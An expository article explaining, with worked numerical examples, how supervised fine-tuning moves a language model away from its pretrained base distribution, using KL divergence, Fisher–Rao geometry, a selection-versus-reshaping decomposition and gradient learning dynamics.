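# How far supervised fine-tuning moves a language model from its pretrained distribution

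## Base models, fine-tuning and the idea of a selected region

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first pretrain it to predict how each document in a very large corpus continues, which produces a *base model*. Given a question, a base model continues the kind of document the question seems to come from, so it won't necessarily answer the question as an assistant would. *Post-training* is all the training after pretraining. It usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of example responses to example prompts. Preference training and reinforcement learning, which push the model toward responses that people or automatic graders score highly, often come next.

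After SFT, the same network responds as an assistant to almost any prompt. In a common informal account, this requires very little change because the base model could already write like an assistant, among many other things, and fine-tuning selects that small region of its possible outputs while leaving the rest mostly intact. Researchers can test this account by measuring how far fine-tuning moves the model's probabilities.

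### One question, many continuations

Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, defines a language model as a conditional distribution over next tokens: for any text so far, it gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

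p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, and the last token yₙ is a special marker that ends the text. To generate text, a program draws one token from the distribution, appends it and repeats. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) describes this process as a tree in which every partial text is a node, every possible next token is a branch and every finished text is a leaf.

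Suppose the prompt is the bare line "What is the boiling point of water on Mount Everest?" Textbooks, forums and test papers all contain lines like it. Four plausible continuations, invented for illustration, are:

| Continuation | Document it suggests |
|---|---|
| Why does rice take longer to cook at altitude? How does a pressure cooker work? | A worksheet with more questions |
| I'm trekking to base camp in April and want to know if I can make proper tea. Thanks in advance! | A forum thread |
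| A. 100 °C  B. 86 °C  C. 71 °C  D. 58 °C | A quiz page |
| About 71 °C, because the air pressure at the summit is roughly a third of that at sea level. | A direct answer |

All four are good predictions of text, but only the last reads as an assistant's reply. Any one wording of that reply has a low probability. If the model gives "About" a probability of 0.05 as the first token, then "71" a probability of 0.4 and "°C" a probability of 0.7, the three together have a probability of 0.014. The same answer could also begin "Water boils at" or "At the summit", so the probability that the model answers at all is the sum of the probabilities of all such wordings.

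Real base models behave this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes continuations from the largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Asked about the purpose of a list in some Python code, it produced four multiple-choice options. A question about why one should eat socks after meditating led to another question and then a page of questions and answers about enlightenment. Only a question about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin got a direct answer, which falsely described pumpkins as strong magnets. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate certain behaviors but did not choose among the outputs.

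GPT-3 answers the Python question about half the time, so a reader who saw only the printed quiz options would badly underestimate how probable an answer was. *Greedy decoding*, which always takes the most probable next token, can mislead in the same way. It shows only the locally most likely choice, as Hewitt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*. A base model could put a fifth of its probability on answers and never produce one under greedy decoding. Finding out what a base model can plausibly write takes many samples or a direct look at the probabilities.

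Both older and newer base models sometimes continue a prompt instead of responding to it. In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave a language model the kind of instructions that crowd workers receive, and listed writing further instructions instead of following the given ones among its common errors. Six years later, Cheng and colleagues saw the same behaviour in three much newer base models. Their prompt described Clara, an overworked pre-med student, and asked for a creative solution to her problem. The Llama-3.1-8B base model continued with a further question about what Clara should do. The Gemma-3-12B base model added marking rules, including partial credit for good ideas. The Qwen3-8B base model began an unrelated passage about enticing donors. Small features of the prompt can determine whether a base model answers at all. Coding prompts that ended with the mark that closes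 a code block often got an empty reply, presumably because such a mark often ends a document, and the researchers had to remove it by hand.

### Supervised fine-tuning

SFT needs a collection of prompts, each with a response worth imitating. A program wraps each pair in a *chat template*: a marker that opens the user's turn, the prompt, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, the response, and a marker that closes it. These formatting tokens separate instruction from response and so, as Hewitt and colleagues explain, determine which tokens count toward the training loss. When someone uses the trained model, a program wraps their message in the same template, and the model continues from the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

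The loss is cross-entropy, the same as in pretraining, but restricted to the response:

L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here θ is the network's weights, x is the prompt inside its template, and yₜ is the response token at position t. With the probabilities from the Everest example, the fragment "About 71 °C" has a loss of 3.00 + 0.92 + 0.36 = 4.27 in natural logarithms, up to rounding. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss falls to 0.84. In this made-up case, most of the initial loss comes from the first token, which marks the continuation as an answer. Because the probabilities at each position sum to one, raising the probability of the example tokens lowers the total probability of the others. The formula does not determine which of those tokens lose probability or which other prompts the change affects.

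The training run can be short. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on 1,000 examples, totalling about 750,000 tokens. They made 15 passes over the data in batches of 32, or roughly 470 updates of the weights. The learning rate, the factor that scales each update, began at 0.00001 and fell to 0.000001. They also added a new token to end each turn, because the existing end-of-text token might carry other meanings from pretraining. They chose checkpoints by hand from between the fifth and tenth pass, because they had found that the model's fit to held-out text did not track the quality of its answers.

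*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) notes that a base model can serve as a rudimentary assistant if its input looks like a dialogue between a user and a helpful assistant. An early version of this method placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. The weights stay fixed, but the dialogue format makes helpful replies the most probable continuation. In a study by Ouyang and colleagues, human raters preferred GPT-3 with a well-made prompt of examples to plain GPT-3, the SFT model to both, and the model further trained with reinforcement learning to all three. Prompting alone therefore accounts for part of the improvement in quality. Comparing a base model given a bare question with a tuned model given the same question in its chat template changes both the prompt format and the weights.

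### Entropy and KL divergence

Two quantities from information theory make talk of "narrow" and "close" precise. The *entropy* of a distribution P measures how uncertain its outcome is:

H(P) = − Σ P(z) log P(z)

Entropy is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms and in bits when calculated with base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. Suppose a prompt has only two outcomes, "the model answers" and "the model does something else", and the base model answers with probability 0.10 and the tuned model with probability 0.99. The base model's entropy is then 0.33 nats and the tuned model's is 0.06, so tuning has made the outcome more predictable. However, a model that answered with probability 0.01 would also have an entropy of 0.06 nats, because entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, not which outcomes are likely.

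*KL divergence* compares two distributions. It is the average log-ratio between the probabilities that two models give to text, where the text comes from the first of them:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log [P(z) / Q(z)]

It is zero when the two agree everywhere and positive otherwise. It is also lopsided. In the example, KL(tuned‖base) is 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.90), or 2.22 nats. The reverse, KL(base‖tuned), is 0.10 · ln(0.10/0.99) + 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.01), or 3.82 nats. The gap widens as the tuned model gives up everything except answering:

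| Tuned model's probability of answering | KL(tuned‖base), nats | KL(base‖tuned), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.22 | 3.82 |
| 0.9999 | 2.30 | 7.96 |
| 1 | 2.30 | infinite |

The middle column averages over what the tuned model writes. It measures how plausible those texts were under the base model, so the loss of the worksheets and forum threads barely affects it. The right-hand column averages over what the base model writes, so every lost continuation counts heavily. A small KL(tuned‖base) therefore shows that the base model could already produce the tuned model's output, but it shows very little about whether the tuned model can still produce the rest of the base model's output.

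Both quantities add up along a text. Cheng and colleagues prove that the uncertainty at each token, summed over a whole response and averaged over possible responses, equals the total entropy of the response's length and content. KL divergence follows the same kind of rule. Even a small divergence of 0.05 nats per token comes to 20 nats over a 400-token answer, so the tuned model typically gives its own answers nearly 500 million times the probability that the base model gives them. A claim that a tuned model is "close" to its base therefore needs to specify whether the divergence is per token or per response.

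SFT minimises a KL divergence too, but from the example responses to the model. The cross-entropy loss equals the entropy of the examples, which training cannot change, plus KL(examples‖model). Neither term involves the base model. Some reinforcement learning methods add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, as Ouyang and colleagues did. Plain SFT has no such penalty, so if a tuned model stays near its base, it does so because training started there, took small steps and stopped early.

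### Where the picture came from

In January 2022, OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, which introduced its instruction-following models, already described fine-tuning as a process that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 had but that were hard to draw out with prompts. It argued that the new training could not teach the model much because it used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining. This is a fair reason to doubt that the model gained much new knowledge, but a weak reason to think its probabilities changed little, because a brief training run can still make a rare kind of continuation nearly certain. The announcement also reported an "alignment tax", a loss of performance on some academic language tasks, which OpenAI reduced by mixing some of GPT-3's original training data back in. This loss is evidence that fine-tuning can also change the rest of the model,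 although the training in question included reinforcement learning.

The more theoretical version came from people thinking about base models. In the essay *Simulators*, published in September, the pseudonymous writer Janus (2022) argues that a model such as GPT-3 is a simulator, rather than an agent with goals or an oracle that tries to give true answers. Its training rewards realistic continuation, and a realistic continuation of a question may answer it, elaborate on it or carry on a story. Janus distinguishes the simulator, which is the learned rule that turns any text into a distribution over next tokens, from the simulacra, which are the characters and processes that appear when a program applies the rule repeatedly. Janus compares the rule to the laws of physics, which are the same for a student who passes a test and one who fails it. On this view, following instructions is "only an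 exploitable subset" of the patterns in human language that the model has learned.

A base model can combine familiar pieces into situations that nobody has written about, and most prompts that yield coherent text never occurred in its training data. Janus therefore rejects the idea that the model stores a catalogue of authors and uses the prompt to look one up. For the idea of a selected region, this means that an assistant's reply can have substantial probability under a base model even if the corpus contained no such reply and no such assistant.

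Andreas reached a similar position in December 2022 and supported it with a small experiment. He generated an encyclopedia of 10,000 articles, each containing ten propositions, with three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions between them. Each article had one author, whose type was not stated. Andreas then trained a small recurrent network on the articles. The encyclopedia as a whole was incoherent, but most of the articles the network produced were coherent. Of these articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear classifier predicted the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the initial state to the average state for A-type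 articles, the network produced A-type propositions 89% of the time.

The network in this experiment represents a population of authors, and the right internal state makes it write as one of them. Andreas finds the same pattern at larger scale in earlier work by others. One group of researchers used questions chosen so that the most common answer on the internet is wrong. Attributing the answers to a careful professor raised the share of truthful answers from about 38% to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories pushed it below 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the questions. Selection had limits, since 42% of the answers were still wrong under the professor prompt. Some of the sample texts that open Andreas's essay come from a model that had been trained on instructions, so the toy encyclopedia is clearer evidence about the effects of training on prediction alone.

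Both janus and Andreas wrote mainly about context, which leaves the weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so treating it as the same kind of selection requires a further assumption. Jozdien (2022), in *[ASoT] Finetuning, RL, and GPT's world prior*, made that assumption explicit. In this account, a base model has a prior over the possible worlds that its text might describe. Fine-tuning on polite, uncontroversial text is evidence that the model is in a world where such text is common, so the prior shifts toward those worlds and narrows. Little in the training pushes the model to rearrange the continuations that the new data does not favour. Jozdien used this to explain why an OpenAI model tuned on approved responses would hedge at length when asked whether bugs are real, and why it returned to a pleasant tone after someone inserted a hostile sentence. Jozdien expresses only moderate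 confidence and offers no measurements, but the post contains nearly all of the selected-region idea.

The best-known wording followed in May 2023, when Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*. It holds that a model gains almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment then teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". They inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough for alignment, and offered their model tuned on 1,000 examples as support. The word "subdistribution" turned a claim about knowledge into one about probability, since it suggests that tuning isolates part of the base model's distribution. The hypothesis does not specify how probable that part was before tuning, or what happens to the rest of the distribution.

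In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) observe that the hypothesis also leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. Some supporters have therefore pointed to how few examples adaptation needs, others to how few parameters have to change, and others to prompts that work without changing the weights. Critics have taken the hypothesis to predict that performance levels off after very little tuning, and have then found tasks where it keeps rising. Vergara-Browne and colleagues propose measuring the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the pretrained model. Under this measure, the hypothesis is that the program is short for many difficult tasks. The researchers concede that no principled line separates short from long, so they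 study the trade-off between length and score. Their definition clarifies arguments about performance, but it does not show how far the distribution has moved, because a short program could wipe out everything else the base model was able to write.

A related idea is the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, in which post-training refines one character, the Assistant, out of the many that a base model can simulate.

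### Five claims in one picture

What people mean by "fine-tuning selects a region" comes apart into five claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

1. Assistant answers already have appreciable probability in the base model. The test is to sample from the base model, or to add up its probabilities, and see how often it answers. For GPT-3 and the Python question the figure was about one half; for other prompts it could be one in a thousand.
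2. The tuned model stays close to the base model. Here the natural measure is KL(tuned‖base) on the tuned model's own responses, or a count of the positions where the tuned model picks a token that the base model ranked low.
3. A small change to the weights is enough. This concerns the size and structure of the difference between two sets of parameters.
4. The resulting region is narrow. The evidence is the entropy or variety of many responses to the same prompt.
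5. The rest of the distribution survives. To check this one has to go back to prompts and abilities outside the fine-tuning data, or try to recover the base model's old behaviour.

Some of these constrain one another. If a base model answers a certain prompt only once in a thousand tries, a model that always answers it can't be very close to the base model on that prompt. Narrowness also conflicts with closeness. If a base model spreads its probability over thousands of phrasings, a tuned model moves further from it as it concentrates more tightly on a few.

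The size of a change in a model's weights doesn't determine how much its outputs change. Shuffling the hidden units inside a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights a lot but leaves every output probability the same. Conversely, adding a large constant to one token's score changes a single number but can make the model repeat that token forever. A small weight update is therefore poor evidence that behaviour has changed little, unless someone also measures the behaviour.

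Claims about narrowness, like claims about closeness, need to state their unit. Cheng and colleagues found cases in story writing where tuned models were more predictable per token than their base models but had higher total entropy over the whole response, partly because their stories were longer. Whether the region shrank in those cases depends on whether its size is measured by entropy per token or over the whole response.

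Whether a pretrained ability survives fine-tuning is the hardest to judge from ordinary use, because the chat template stays in place. When Cheng and colleagues passed an unfinished sentence to instruction-tuned models as a user's message, the models often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of continuing the text. Tuning might have damaged their ability to continue text, but it is equally possible that the template marked the sentence as a message to an assistant and that they would have finished it without the template.

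The models in that comparison had also been through more than SFT, as have the models in much of the published evidence. Companies tend to release a base model and a finished assistant, without the checkpoints in between. The responses that Ouyang and colleagues set beside GPT-3's quiz options and story assignments came from a model trained with SFT, then reinforcement learning with further pretraining text mixed in. Such pairs are informative about the base model and the combined effect of all later training. To attribute a shift to SFT, a researcher needs the checkpoint from just after that stage, or a training run that stops there.

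## What "manifold" and "region" mean mathematically

Informal accounts of fine-tuning sometimes call the selected region a "manifold" and describe the tuned model as staying on it. In mathematics, a manifold is a space that looks flat up close, as the Earth's surface does to someone standing on it. At every point there are a fixed number of independent directions in which to move, which makes it possible to define lengths and shortest paths. In writing about language models, the word can mean a set of texts, a family of probability distributions, or a surface formed by a network's internal states, and closeness to the base model means something different in each case.

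### Sets of texts

Texts are discrete, so the texts a base model gives high probability do not form a manifold. No text lies halfway between "About 71 °C" and "About 72 °C", for example, so you cannot move gradually from one to the other. The set of high-probability texts also has no natural edge. A language model scores each possible next token and converts the scores to probabilities with the *softmax* function, which never returns zero. Every string of tokens therefore has some probability, as Vieira, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings*.

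A base model can in principle write anything, so picking out a smaller set of outputs requires either a probability threshold or a rule about content. A threshold works badly because probability shrinks with every token, so an ordinary 300-token answer can be far less probable than a short piece of nonsense. The *assistant region* is instead defined by content, as the set of finished continuations that read as an assistant's answer to the prompt. Working with this region requires probabilities but no geometry.

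### Families of distributions

A next-token distribution is a list of positive numbers that sum to one. With a vocabulary of three tokens, the possible lists fill the inside of a triangle. With 100,000 tokens, they fill a shape with 99,999 dimensions. This shape is a smooth manifold as long as no probability is zero. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) note in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* that zeros would add edges and corners.

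The distribution a network produces changes smoothly as its weights change, so the distributions from all possible weight settings form a smooth family. Every weight setting gives a member of this family, so fine-tuning can only move the model within it, and the useful question is how far the model moves.

The *Fisher–Rao metric* gives the standard measure of distance here. For a small change in the probabilities, the squared length is

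ds² = Σᵢ (dpᵢ)² / pᵢ

Dividing by pᵢ gives the same change in probability more weight when the outcome is rare. With two possible outcomes, a move from 1% to 1.1% has about 25 times the squared length of a move from 50% to 50.1%.

This formula is preferred because of a theorem by the statistician Nikolai Chentsov, which Picozzi (2026) applies to language models in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*. Up to an overall scale, the Fisher–Rao metric is the only one that stays the same when outcomes are split into sub-outcomes in fixed proportions. Suppose a coin's chance of heads rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The straight-line distance between the two lists of probabilities is 0.141. If we also record the toss of a second, fair coin, there are four outcomes and the straight-line distance falls to 0.100, even though the second coin carries no information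 about the first. The Fisher–Rao distance is 0.201 in both cases.

Longer distances also have a simple formula. An appendix to *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026) shows that taking the square root of every probability places each distribution on a sphere. The distance between P and Q is then twice the angle between their points:

d(P, Q) = 2 arccos Σᵢ √(PᵢQᵢ)

This distance is never more than π, whereas KL divergence has no upper limit. For nearby distributions, the KL divergence in either direction is approximately half the squared distance. The approximation fails for large moves. When the probability of answering goes from 0.10 to 0.99, as in the earlier example, half the squared distance is 2.64, while the two KL divergences are 2.22 and 3.82 nats.

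The same appendix expresses the metric in terms of weights. For a small weight change dθ, the KL divergence is about ½ dθᵀF dθ, where F is the *Fisher information matrix*. Weight changes in some directions have zero length under F because they do not change the distribution to first order, which supports the earlier point that the size of a weight update is poor evidence about behaviour.

### Surfaces in activation space

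An *activation* is the list of numbers that a layer of the network computes at one position in the text. Activations for related concepts often lie along curves or surfaces. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes internal features that track how many characters a line of text already contains. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports a roughly spherical arrangement of stars and constellations in seven open models.

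Distances between activations depend on an arbitrary choice of units. Suppose a toy network's last activation is a single number h, and its two possible next tokens have scores h and −h. If h starts at 0, each token has probability 0.5, and raising h by 0.1 changes the distribution by 0.005 nats. Multiplying the activation by 10 and dividing the weights applied to it by 10 would leave the network's outputs the same for every text, but the step would have length 1 instead of 0.1. In a real network, the layers that follow can undo any invertible linear transformation of a layer's activations in the same way. Picozzi therefore argues that a model's behaviour determines the geometry of its outputs, up to changes that leave the outputs unchanged, but not the geometry of its activations.

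One remedy is to measure an activation change by what it does to the output. For a small change δh,

KL(p_h ‖ p_{h+δh}) ≈ ½ δhᵀG δh

The matrix G expresses the output's Fisher–Rao metric in terms of activations at the chosen layer. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) derives its form at the last layer. Each token has a vector that the network compares with the activation to compute the token's score. G is the covariance of these vectors under the current next-token probabilities. At earlier layers, G also depends on how the remaining layers transform a change in the activation. Rescaling the activations changes G in the opposite way, so the product stays the same.

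Picozzi tested the formula by making small edits to activations a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through the network. The 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt covered 11 models from six families, with between 125 million and 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, without any fitted scale. The test involved no fine-tuning, so it supports the local formula but does not justify extending it to a change as large as the one from base model to assistant.

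Picozzi also compared ten independently trained models on a shared set of texts, measuring the distances between each model's next-token distributions and between its mid-layer activations, and checking whether these distances put pairs of texts in the same order across models. The average rank correlation was 0.88 for output distances and 0.62 for activation distances. Randomly changing the activation coordinates without altering the models' behaviour steadily lowered the activation-based correlation but did not change the output-based one.

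It can also be doubtful whether a surface in activation space exists at all, because researchers fit a smooth surface through a finite number of observed activations. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a closed curve through seven average activations in Llama-3.1-8B, one for each day of the week, and another through the corresponding output distributions. Distances along the two curves correlated at 0.99. However, in *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the gaps between the days. When they moved an early-layer activation around the ring at a constant speed, the output hardly changed near each day, then changed quickly on the way to the next. Adding a time of day to the prompt moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. They concluded that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Steering near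 the output, as Wurgaft and colleagues had done, gave smoother changes.

*Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reports a statistical test on the input vectors that represent individual tokens in several open models. The test frequently rejected the assumption that these vectors lie on a smooth surface. Mabrok's smooth-manifold hypothesis concerns later layers, where the vectors also reflect context.

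Two models can have similar outputs without having similar activations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation comes close to matching their internal representations. A small KL divergence between a tuned model and its base therefore shows only that their outputs are similar, and their internal representations must be compared separately.

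### Selection cost and reshaping cost

For outputs, the informal picture has an exact form. Fix a prompt. Let p be the base model's distribution over finished responses, let A be the assistant region, and let p(A) be the probability that the base model's response falls inside it. Discarding every response outside A and rescaling the rest gives the conditional distribution

p(y | A) = p(y) / p(A), for y in A

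Now let q be the distribution of any tuned model that puts all its probability on A. Since p(y) = p(A) · p(y | A) for every response that q can produce,

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]
= Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / (p(A) · p(y | A))]
= −ln p(A) + KL(q ‖ p(· | A))

The first term, *selection*, depends only on how rare assistant answers were in the base model. The second, *reshaping*, measures how much the tuned model changes the relative probabilities of different answers. The derivation does not depend on how the model was trained, so it holds for SFT, reinforcement learning, and prompting, which leaves the weights unchanged.

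The reshaping term is zero only when q equals p(· | A). Under this pure selection, an answer that was twice as probable as another stays twice as probable. Vieira and colleagues observe that conditioning is the only way to stay inside a set and preserve all such ratios. A person could do it by hand by sampling from the base model and discarding whatever does not read as an assistant's answer. If tuning only selected a "subdistribution" in the strict sense, the tuned model's responses would be statistically indistinguishable from the remaining samples.

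Suppose one base continuation in 1,000 is assistant-like. Pure selection then costs −ln 0.001, or 6.9 nats per response. Spread over 300 tokens, this is 0.023 nats per token, even though the tuned model has given up continuations that made up 99.9% of the base model's probability. A tuned model can therefore be both close to its base and narrow. The logarithm keeps the cost low for much rarer regions too:

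| Base model's probability of an assistant answer | Selection cost, nats | Per token over 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| 1 in 10 | 2.30 | 0.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.023 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.046 |

Reshaping can add far more to the divergence than selecting a region does. Suppose the base model's assistant-like answers have an entropy of 0.5 nats per token, or 150 nats over 300 tokens. If a tuned model always gave the same typical answer, the reshaping term would be about 150 nats, more than twenty times the term for selecting a one-in-a-thousand region. A large total divergence is therefore compatible with assistant answers having been common in the base model. A small total is more informative because the reshaping term is never negative, so a total of K nats implies that p(A) was at least e⁻ᴷ.

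Vieira and colleagues proved the same identity for a different set, the token sequences that a tokenizer can produce. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, always splits a given text the same way, but a model can also generate that text through other splits that never occur in training data. The researchers excluded those other splits and measured the effect on two collections of text. On both, the loss fell by 1.4 bits per string for Llama-3.1-8B and by 1.9 bits for the smallest GPT-2 model. The reduction was the same on both because it equals −log₂ of the probability that the model assigns to the set, which does not depend on the test text. A reduction of 1.4 bits means that about 38% of the strings Llama generates use only the tokenizer's splits.

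In the reverse direction, KL(p‖q) is infinite, as it was earlier for a model that always answers, because q gives the worksheet and the forum thread zero probability. This is true however little tuning changes the relative probabilities of the answers inside the region.

Real tuned models never give the outside exactly zero, since they use softmax too. An exact formula in *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026) covers this case. If s is the base model's probability of the region and m is the tuned model's,

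KL(q‖p) = kl(m‖s) + m · KL(inside) + (1 − m) · KL(outside)

Here kl(m‖s) is the divergence between the two-way choices "in the region" and "out of it", and the other terms compare the two models' relative probabilities on each side. If s = 0.001, m = 0.99 and the relative probabilities on each side are unchanged, KL(q‖p) is 6.78 nats, just under the 6.91 for exact confinement. KL(p‖q) is 4.59 nats, whereas exact confinement would make it infinite. Because the out-of-region term has weight (1 − m), what the tuned model does on the rare occasions when it stops acting as an assistant has very little effect on KL(q‖p).

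### Which tokens carry the cost

The cost of selection has to fall somewhere along the response. The chain rule for KL divergence, which *Sparse but Critical* (2026) states for language models, makes the total equal to the sum of the divergences at each position, averaged over text that the tuned model writes:

KL(q‖p) = Σₜ E_q [KL(q(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ‖ p(· | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))]

For pure selection, each token's share has a simple form. Let h be the probability that the base model, continuing from the text so far, will end up inside the region. A theorem in *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on forcing models to obey a grammar, shows that conditioning multiplies each token's probability by the value of h after that token divided by the value before it. The logarithm of this ratio is the token's share of the cost. Here is an invented response that begins "Happy to help":

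| Text so far | Base model's chance of ending in the region | Cost of the latest step, nats |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.001 | |
| Happy | 0.2 | 5.30 |
| Happy to | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Happy to help | 0.99 | 0.21 |
| The finished response | 1 | 0.01 |

The first two tokens account for 97% of the divergence from the base model. If the base model gives "Happy" a probability of 0.002, selection alone raises it to 0.4. After the third token, the base model already writes as an assistant and needs almost no further correction. An average of 0.023 nats per token can therefore result from a large change at the start of a response and almost none afterwards.

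The divergence can also fall elsewhere. A base model might answer the question and then continue to the next question on the worksheet. If the region includes only responses that stop after the answer, h stays low throughout the answer, and most of the divergence falls on the end-of-text token. How real fine-tuned models differ from their base models at each position has to be measured.

Pure selection also has to account for how the text is likely to continue after each token, because an acceptable first token may lead mostly to forum posts. Conditioning lowers the probability of such a token in advance, while banning only clearly wrong tokens leaves it too high, a distortion that Vieira and colleagues call "warping". A tuned network has to build this lookahead into its next-token probabilities, and the identity does not explain how gradient descent might do so.

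### Who draws the boundary

The region depends on the prompt, and so does the KL divergence needed to restrict the model to it. Published KL figures usually average over many prompts, which can hide large differences. If the base model answers half the prompts with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.001, restricting it to answers requires an average KL divergence of 3.8 nats. Taking the negative logarithm of the average probability would give only 1.4 nats.

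The region also depends on what counts as an assistant's answer. A quiz page that prints its solution and a forum user who replies "71ish" both answer the Everest question. Suppose a lenient judge accepts both, and one base continuation in ten qualifies. A stricter judge also requires a helpful tone and a clean ending, and accepts one in 1,000. For a tuned model that always satisfies the stricter judge, the total KL divergence is the same under both definitions. But selection accounts for 2.3 nats of it under the first and 6.9 under the second, so changing the definition moves 4.6 nats from reshaping to selection. Any claim that tuning "mostly selects" therefore needs a definition of the region that someone fixed before looking at the tuned model. Otherwise, one could draw the boundary tightly around whatever the tuned model writes and call most of the change selection.

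Even with a fixed definition, p(A) is hard to measure when it is small. A researcher who draws 1,000 samples from the base model will miss a one-in-a-thousand region about 37% of the time. The researcher can instead sample from a version of the model tilted toward the region and then reweight the results. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) refines this method with a learned estimate of the chance that an unfinished text will end up in the region. That chance is the quantity h that determines how the selection cost is spread over the tokens.

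## Theory: how a small gradient step moves a whole class of responses

An SFT dataset may contain only a thousand prompts with one response each, yet the tuned model answers new prompts with responses that are not in the dataset. Training on a few responses must therefore raise the probability of many others. This happens because each example changes weights that the network also uses for other prompts. How far the effect spreads determines whether the assistant's behaviour generalises and how much of the base model's other behaviour remains.

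### The gradient at one token

Researchers call the score zₖ that a token k receives before the softmax its *logit*. If the next token in the example is y, the loss at that position is

−log p_y = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂zₖ = pₖ − 1 for the example's token, and pₖ for every other token

The gradient is thus the list of predicted probabilities minus a "one-hot" list, which has a 1 for the correct token and 0 elsewhere. Gradient descent moves the logits in the opposite direction, so it raises the correct token's logit in proportion to one minus that token's probability and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its own probability. If the base model gives the opening word "Happy" a probability of 0.002, the upward push on its logit is 0.998. A later word that already has a probability of 0.99 gets a push of only 0.01. Most of the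 training signal therefore comes from tokens to which the base model gives low probability.

Suppose that only four first tokens are possible after the Everest question, and that a step with a learning rate of 0.1 acts directly on their logits. The example response begins with "About":

| First token | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
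| About | 0.050 | +0.095 | 0.0564 | +0.121 |
| Why | 0.400 | −0.040 | 0.3945 | −0.014 |
| I'm | 0.300 | −0.030 | 0.2988 | −0.004 |
| A. | 0.250 | −0.025 | 0.2503 | +0.001 |

The most probable alternative loses the most probability, and the least probable one gains slightly because its logit falls by less than the average. Pure selection would have scaled all three alternatives down by the same factor. Even in this simple case, a gradient step also changes the probabilities of the alternatives relative to each other.

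### From one prompt to another

A real network has no separate logits for each prompt. It computes all of them from one set of weights, so training on prompt x also changes the output at another prompt x′. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one small step into three factors:

Δ log p(· | x′) ≈ −η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

η is the learning rate. The formula follows from the chain rule. G is the gradient on the logits at the training example, and multiplying it by the derivatives of those logits gives the change in each weight. Multiplying the weight changes by the derivatives of the logits at x′ gives the change in those logits. The softmax turns changes in logits into changes in log-probability. The formula leaves out terms proportional to η², which are negligible for a single small step.

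The gap G is the predicted distribution minus the one-hot target. It gives the size and direction of the push, and it shrinks as the model fits the example.

The factor A depends only on the model's current prediction at x′. It subtracts the average logit change, weighted by the current probabilities, from each logit's change. In the table, this subtraction is why "A." can gain probability even though its logit fell.

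The *kernel* K connects the two prompts. Each of its entries pairs a token i at x′ with a token j at x, and sums over all the weights w in the network:

K(x′, x)ᵢⱼ = Σ_w (∂zᵢ(x′)/∂w) · (∂zⱼ(x)/∂w)

The entry is large and positive when the weights that raise token j at x also raise token i at x′. It is zero when the two logits depend on different weights, and negative when the same weights push them in opposite directions. Researchers call the matrix of these entries the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. Through this kernel, training on one example could change a whole class of responses. For example, if one weight adds a constant to the logit of "About" in every context, it contributes to the kernel for every pair of prompts, so training on an example about Everest makes "About" more likely everywhere. A weight that affects the output only after the markers of a chat template contributes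 only when both prompts use the template.

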